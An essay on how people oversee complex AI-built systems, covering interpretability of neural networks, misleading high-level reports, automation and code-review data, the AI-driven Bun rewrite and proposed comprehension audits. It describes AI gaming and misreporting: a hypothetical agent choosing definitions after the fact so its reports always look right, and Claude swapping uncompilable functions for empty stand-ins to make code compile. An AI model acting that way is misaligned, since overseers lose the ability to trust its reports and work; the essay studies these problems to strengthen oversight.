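Researchers have long hoped to find a natural set of parts in artificial neural networks. Single neurons turned out to be poor candidates, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. If a feature is active mainly in text about Einstein, for example, researchers label it "Einstein".

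The researcher chooses the length of the list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight lists for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two lists for Gemma 2 2B, a newer model. They wanted to know whether any list was canonical, meaning unique, complete and made up only of features that could not be split further.

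To look for omissions, researchers added features from longer lists to shorter ones and measured whether the combined list reproduced the network's activity more accurately. Many of the added features improved the accuracy, so the shorter lists had missed something. Of the 1,536 features in one list, 657 had no close counterpart in the list half its size, including one that was active for the phrase "make sure".

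Longer lists had a different fault. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A short list might have six features, one for each color and shape, so a blue square takes two of them to describe. A longer list might have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square takes only one. Sparse autoencoders are trained to use few features at a time, so the longer list scores better even though it adds no information.

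Leask and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small by applying a second sparse autoencoder to the features from the first. The feature for "Einstein" split into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the features.

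Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose the length of the list to suit the task. They studied only two models and no very large lists, and they don't rule out that another method could find canonical units.

Their results count against the strongest form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which every good description of a system would have the same parts. They are compatible with a weaker form, because many features recurred in lists of different lengths. A system may have no single correct description, just as drivers and geologists need different maps of the same country, but a description can still be wrong about the system.

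### A dictionary that can match anything

The faithfulness test described earlier relies on a map that translates between the detailed and high-level descriptions. If an AI can choose the map freely, the test may become worthless.

Suppose a machine passes through the states 7, 3, 9 and 1, and someone claims that it is counting to four. The claim fits if we use a dictionary in which 7 means "one", 3 means "two", 9 means "three" and 1 means "four". With another dictionary, the same states are a countdown, so the counting comes entirely from the dictionary.

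Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that something similar can happen with neural networks, even when researchers test them by intervening. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- The network loses no information about its input at any stage.
- At every stage, some internal state would produce each possible output.
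- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, a sufficiently complicated map makes the network match any algorithm for the task when researchers intervene in the usual way. It does this by computing the algorithm's answer and then selecting an internal state that leads the network to the same answer.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on small language models called Pythia. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a coin, and Bob gave it to", where the right answer is "Ann". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and picks one. With a complicated map, the algorithm matched even untrained models, which had random settings and could not do the task. The map correctly predicted the result of 100 percent of the test interventions.

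Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the network's numbers before reading them, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's ability at the task. This makes them look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that intuition. They also cite evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, which linear maps would miss.

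For now, allowing only linear maps seems reasonable for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no large pretrained language model is known to use a variable stored in nonlinear form, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do. But researchers have mostly searched for such variables with linear tools, so they may have missed them in large models.

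Flexible definitions can have the same effect in a company. Suppose an agent reports every month that 90 percent of projects are "on track", and decides what "on track" means for each project after seeing how it went. The report will always look right, and the owner can't learn anything from it. Definitions are more useful if the agent has to write them down beforehand and keep them short enough for a person to apply.

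### Fixing what the AI has to report

The most direct remedy is for people to choose the variables themselves. The factory's owner can require every report to include the safety margin and define "wide" in units an inspector can measure. Then an agent can't drop the margin to make room for something else.

This protects only against dangers that people have thought of. The definitions can also become outdated when an AI redesigns the system. For example, a company that tracks overdue invoices might let its agents start settling accounts continuously, without invoices. The number of overdue invoices would then fall to zero whether or not customers were paying. Someone has to review the list after each redesign, and a report should also have room for problems that are not on the list.

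Overseers could also have several models describe the same system independently. This helps less if the models make the same mistakes, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment sometimes did.

Disagreement between two models is also hard to interpret, because both can describe a system honestly using different categories. One may describe a blue object and a square object where the other describes a blue square. Comparing their forecasts for the same events is more informative than comparing their words.

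A second model could also look for what the first one left out. The owner could give it the factory report and ask for two situations that look the same in the report but that she would want to treat differently. Any of the four pairs in the factory example would qualify, since the two states in each pair have the same profit but only one leads to an accident. The second model would still need access to the original records and some idea of what the owner cares about.

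The last remedy is to test a description on interventions that differ in kind from those used to build it. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, complicated maps did well on fresh examples of the kind they had trained on, even for the random models, but failed when the test sentences contained only names that had not appeared in training. An owner who built a description from ordinary months should therefore test it on something like the loss of a supplier, since another ordinary month would reveal much less.

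Such tests can show whether a description is accurate about its target, but not whether it has the right target. The report on demand and costs would correctly predict the factory's profit after any change to demand, costs or the safety margin, so an owner who tested only its profit forecasts would never find out about the accidents.

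## Going down a level when the high-level view fails

After the first accident, the factory's owner would know that her report had left something out. To find out what, she would have to inspect the machines or ask someone who knows them. Other overseers have to do the same when an abstraction leaks or parts interact unexpectedly, because the cause lies in detail that the high-level description omits.

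Tracing one fault through a million parts can take as few as 60 descriptions, but the last ones describe individual parts and are useful only to someone who can understand them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognize when to intervene and enough control to do it. These abilities can be spread across several people, so the person at the top doesn't have to examine the lower levels personally, but someone must be able to. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist can correct an AI-written report about one patient, while an engineer watches for a gradual decline in the system's accuracy.

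### From purpose to physical form

Most of the levels described so far divide a whole into parts, as a company is divided into departments. In the 1980s, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who had studied how technicians repair electronic equipment, proposed a different kind. His abstraction hierarchy describes the same whole system at five levels, from its purpose at the top to its physical form at the bottom. Each level shows how the system achieves what the level above describes.

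In *Up and down the abstraction hierarchy*, Lorin applies the five levels to a system he works on, which moves new versions of software through testing and on to customers. The table traces an invented fault through that system.

| Level | In this system | What an engineer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Delivering tested versions to customers | A finished version has been waiting since morning |
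| Abstract function | A loop that checks whether each version may move on | The loop is making far fewer checks than usual |
| Generalized function | A queue, a database and a workflow manager | The database is answering slowly |
| Physical function | The specific products, such as the database MySQL Aurora | MySQL is searching every stored version for each check |
| Physical form | Files of code and the machines that run them | A change to one file that morning removed a condition from a database request |

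The engineer moves down a level by asking how the system does something, and up a level by asking why. According to Lorin, people explain a system's intended behavior from the top down and its failures from the bottom up. Someone who knew only the system's purpose could not work out which request had changed, because many other faults would also have delayed the release. Someone looking only at the changed file might not realize that it affected customers.

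Lorin has yet to see a software monitoring tool that supports moving between levels well. At best, the tools link one screen to another. Standard products can't display the top levels, because someone first has to specify what each system is for.

### Showing several levels at once

In the 1990s, Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Kim Vicente tested a display based on Rasmussen's levels. Almost every working day for about six months, six people operated a simulated plant in which pumps and valves supplied two heated water tanks. Three saw only the state of the equipment. The other three also saw higher-level information, such as whether the water and energy entering each tank matched what was leaving it.

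This kind of balance can reveal a fault that no single gauge shows. If 10 liters a second flow into a tank and 7 flow out, the tank should gain 3 liters a second. If it gains only 1, 2 liters a second are escaping somewhere. People with separate gauges could work this out too, but only if they thought to do the subtraction.

The group with the fuller display generally detected faults sooner and diagnosed them more accurately. Within that group, people who reflected on what the display showed learned how the plant worked, but those who reacted only to its surface patterns could end up with shallow knowledge and do no better than people with the ordinary display.

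Each group had three people, so individual differences could account for much of the result. Water and energy also obey conservation laws, which most of a company's activities do not. Money and orders are among the few exceptions. Every order received is either delivered, canceled or waiting, so if those three totals don't add up to the number received, an overseer knows to look at a lower level.

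### The ironies of automation

Vicente's participants practiced almost daily, which the operators of a highly automated plant cannot do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they know how to and leave the rest to the operator. The operator faces the rarest and hardest cases with less practice than before.

Suppose a plant has 200 faults a year and four operators, who each deal with 50. An automatic system is then installed that handles 198 of them. Each operator now deals with a fault about once every two years, and it is usually one the designers did not foresee.

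Watching the system is a poor substitute for practice. Bainbridge cited evidence that even motivated people can't watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. She also warned that the first automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Managers who once did the work they supervise have the same advantage as those first operators, and so do programmers who have learned the details their tools hide.

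The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* extends this argument to AI and concludes that better systems can weaken oversight. It cites flight-simulator experiments in which professional pilots missed problems or followed faulty prompts about 55 percent of the time, even when the information they needed was available.

Weaker oversight may not lead to more harm if the system also makes fewer errors. If a system's errors fall from 100 to 10 a year, and the share that people catch falls from 90 to 50 percent, the number of uncaught errors falls from 10 to 5. If people stop catching any, the number of uncaught errors returns to 10. Harm could still increase if the remaining errors are the most serious ones, so an overseer needs to know what kinds of error remain as well as how many.

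### Review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their number of code changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average developer submitted 44 changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and the company labeled about 90 percent of all changes as written by AI.

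The total number of changes more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Review changed as a result.

| Share of all changes | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

If we apply these shares to the average developer, the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose from about 2 a month to 14. The number that a person commented on in writing rose only from about 8 to 9, and these became a much smaller part of the total. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

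He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. These measures can miss defects and maintenance problems, and they don't show how well people still know the code. Programmers learn about each other's work partly by reviewing it, so a company could be losing this knowledge long before a fault revealed it.

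Something similar may be happening in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code, with fewer human review comments per line. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### Half a million lines in eleven days

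Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, has about 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the original version in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and memory errors kept causing leaks and crashes. In May 2026, he had Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such errors. The translation took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner describes the process in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), where he discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

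Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns. Claude wrote the results into a guide, which Sumner read, and then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. During the translation, Sumner monitored the agents' output and compared much of the new code with the old by eye. He could not have read all of the roughly one million lines the change added. At 300 lines an hour, someone reading day and night for 11 days would finish about 8 percent of them.

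For the rest, Sumner relied on AI reviewers and tests. Two copies of Claude were told to look for mistakes in each piece of new code, without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks on some systems, then had to pass on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports. Sumner also confirmed that the tests were really running.

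When Sumner saw a repeated mistake, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself. At one point, when asked to make the code compile, Claude replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. Sumner added a rule for the reviewers, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

The translation broke 19 things that were known to work before, and the team has since fixed them all. Most of the faults came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked for an error also added a file to a list. Zig always ran this line, but Rust removed it from the version for users, so the file was missing there. The version for developers still worked.

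In another case, an agent wrote 64 as a temporary value where the original had 2,048, and nobody replaced it. This reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the limit.

The new version also brought improvements for Prisma, which runs Bun on its servers and found that a memory leak and a fault in database connections had disappeared. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), which announces a September update, lists 202 fixed issues. That update introduced two faults, which Bun then had to fix. It is unclear how many of these problems the translation caused.

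In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who created Zig, asks why anyone should trust the tests to catch errors in a million lines of unreviewed code when the same tests had missed so many bugs in the old code. This is a strong argument against relying on tests alone, and the tests did miss the 19 faults. But Sumner also had Rust's compiler, which rules out many of the errors the tests had missed, and he could compare the new program with the old one. An entirely new AI-written program would have no old version for comparison.

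The rewrite also depended on someone who knew the lower levels. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists an engineer who knows the codebase very well and an extremely robust set of tests among the rewrite's requirements. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, before AI could help. He also told the agents to keep its structure, so that anyone who understood the Zig code could follow the Rust code. The team could therefore still use what they knew about Bun after every line had been replaced. If the agents had redesigned Bun, it might have passed the same tests, but the team would have had to learn it again.

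### Understanding code that someone else wrote

People may find it harder to check a kind of code they have never written by hand. In a 2026 experiment, Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 developers to learn a new programming library with or without AI help, then tested them without AI. Developers who had used AI scored 17 percent lower and were not significantly faster, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). Those who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

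Bodkin and colleagues report that AI use impaired the developers' conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code, the skills they would need to trace a fault. The experiment covered people learning something new over a short period, so it does not show whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have, or how quickly.

Markus Borg and colleagues asked developers to extend programs that other people had written with or without AI. He and colleagues note that this experiment found no sign that the AI-assisted code was harder to maintain. They also cite research that found AI-generated code weakens developers' understanding and sense of ownership.

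Both findings can be true, because AI-written code may be as readable to a newcomer as any other code while the person who approved it knows less about it than an author would. When a program fails at night, companies often call the person responsible for it, hoping that person already knows where to look. Someone who only approved the code may have to start like a newcomer.

### Asking an AI to explain the fault

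AI can often go down a level itself, as Claude did when it traced Anthropic's crashing jobs to a debugging flag. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers used AI to understand changes or guide their review, and 89 percent checked whether AI comments on a change were valid. One developer described reading the lines a comment referred to and reaching their own conclusion, a check that requires being able to read the code.

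An AI's explanation of a failure can be wrong even if the repair works. Suppose a shop's website stops taking orders at noon, and an AI blames a change that engineers made at eleven. They undo the change and restart the website, and orders resume. But the restart alone might have solved the problem, perhaps by clearing memory that had filled up.

To find out, the engineers can apply the earlier test for a faithful abstraction to this fault by putting the change back into a test copy that is working normally. If the copy stops taking orders, they have good evidence for the AI's explanation. If it keeps working under realistic conditions, it becomes more likely that the restart caused the recovery.

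A person can run this test without reading any code, but they first have to recognize the restart as a rival explanation, and people learn to suspect such causes by working at the lower level. A second AI could also suggest rival explanations, though it might miss the same ones as the first. Overseers can estimate how often an AI's explanations are right by planting faults whose causes they know, but the results may not apply to faults that nobody has imagined.

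Reading the AI's reasoning may not answer the question either. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor.

### Keeping people able to go down

The World Economic Forum article suggests that people who work with AI should regularly practice without it, as pilots do when they turn off the autopilot. An engineer who works without AI one day in ten loses at most a tenth of her output, however fast the AI is. If AI doubles what she can do in a day, she loses 5 percent.

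Rotation could spread the practice across a system. If ten engineers each move to a different module every month, they can cover 40 modules in four months. They would need to do difficult work as well as routine tasks, or they would still be unprepared for the faults that AI can't solve. Rotation becomes less useful as a system grows. The same ten engineers would need more than eight years to cover 1,000 modules.

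Drills can cover rarer problems. A company could plant a fault in a test copy of its system and measure how long its engineers take to find it without AI. Bainbridge thought simulators were useful for training, but pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She therefore recommended teaching general strategies for diagnosis rather than fixed responses to particular alarms.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which work like an oral exam. An independent auditor chooses a piece of AI research or development and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI help. As a group, they must thoroughly understand its design and how the code behaves. They need not explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because even experts often don't know. If they fail, work on that piece stops until they can explain it.

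A random sample can expose a common problem, as it can with AI-written reports. If a laboratory's staff do not understand one in ten of their contributions, 29 random audits have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that they don't understand. The proposal is untested, and someone who can explain a program may still be unable to repair it. A company could combine the audits with drills, which test repair directly.

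Review points between stages let people correct errors before they spread. In *Interpretable Context Methodology*, Van Clief and McDermott (2026) describe a method in which an AI agent saves the result of each stage as a text file, which a person can read and edit before the next stage begins. They acknowledge that the method, which suits work with a fixed order of steps, is a poor fit for many agents working at once.

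Sumner's translation guide was a review point of this kind. It had about 600 lines, according to Gergely, so one person could read it in a couple of hours. Correcting one of its rules could prevent the same mistake in hundreds of files. Some mistakes still occurred, such as when Rust removed a check.

A company can also limit how quickly its system changes, so that people's knowledge stays current. If agents replace a random 2 percent of the code each month, about 78 percent of the code an engineer knew a year ago is still there. At 10 percent a month, only 28 percent is left. The loss matters less if the interfaces and overall structure stay the same, as they largely did in Bun.

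Strict limits on changes slow development. To keep each reviewer's workload constant, the company that He and colleagues studied would have had to let the number of changes grow by half instead of tripling, and it would probably have fallen behind its competitors. A limit on only the most important modules would slow development less, and could apply to changes in their interfaces first.

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, and to keep a record of the code that people no longer review. An overseer could use that record to choose where to send engineers next and which modules to include in drills.
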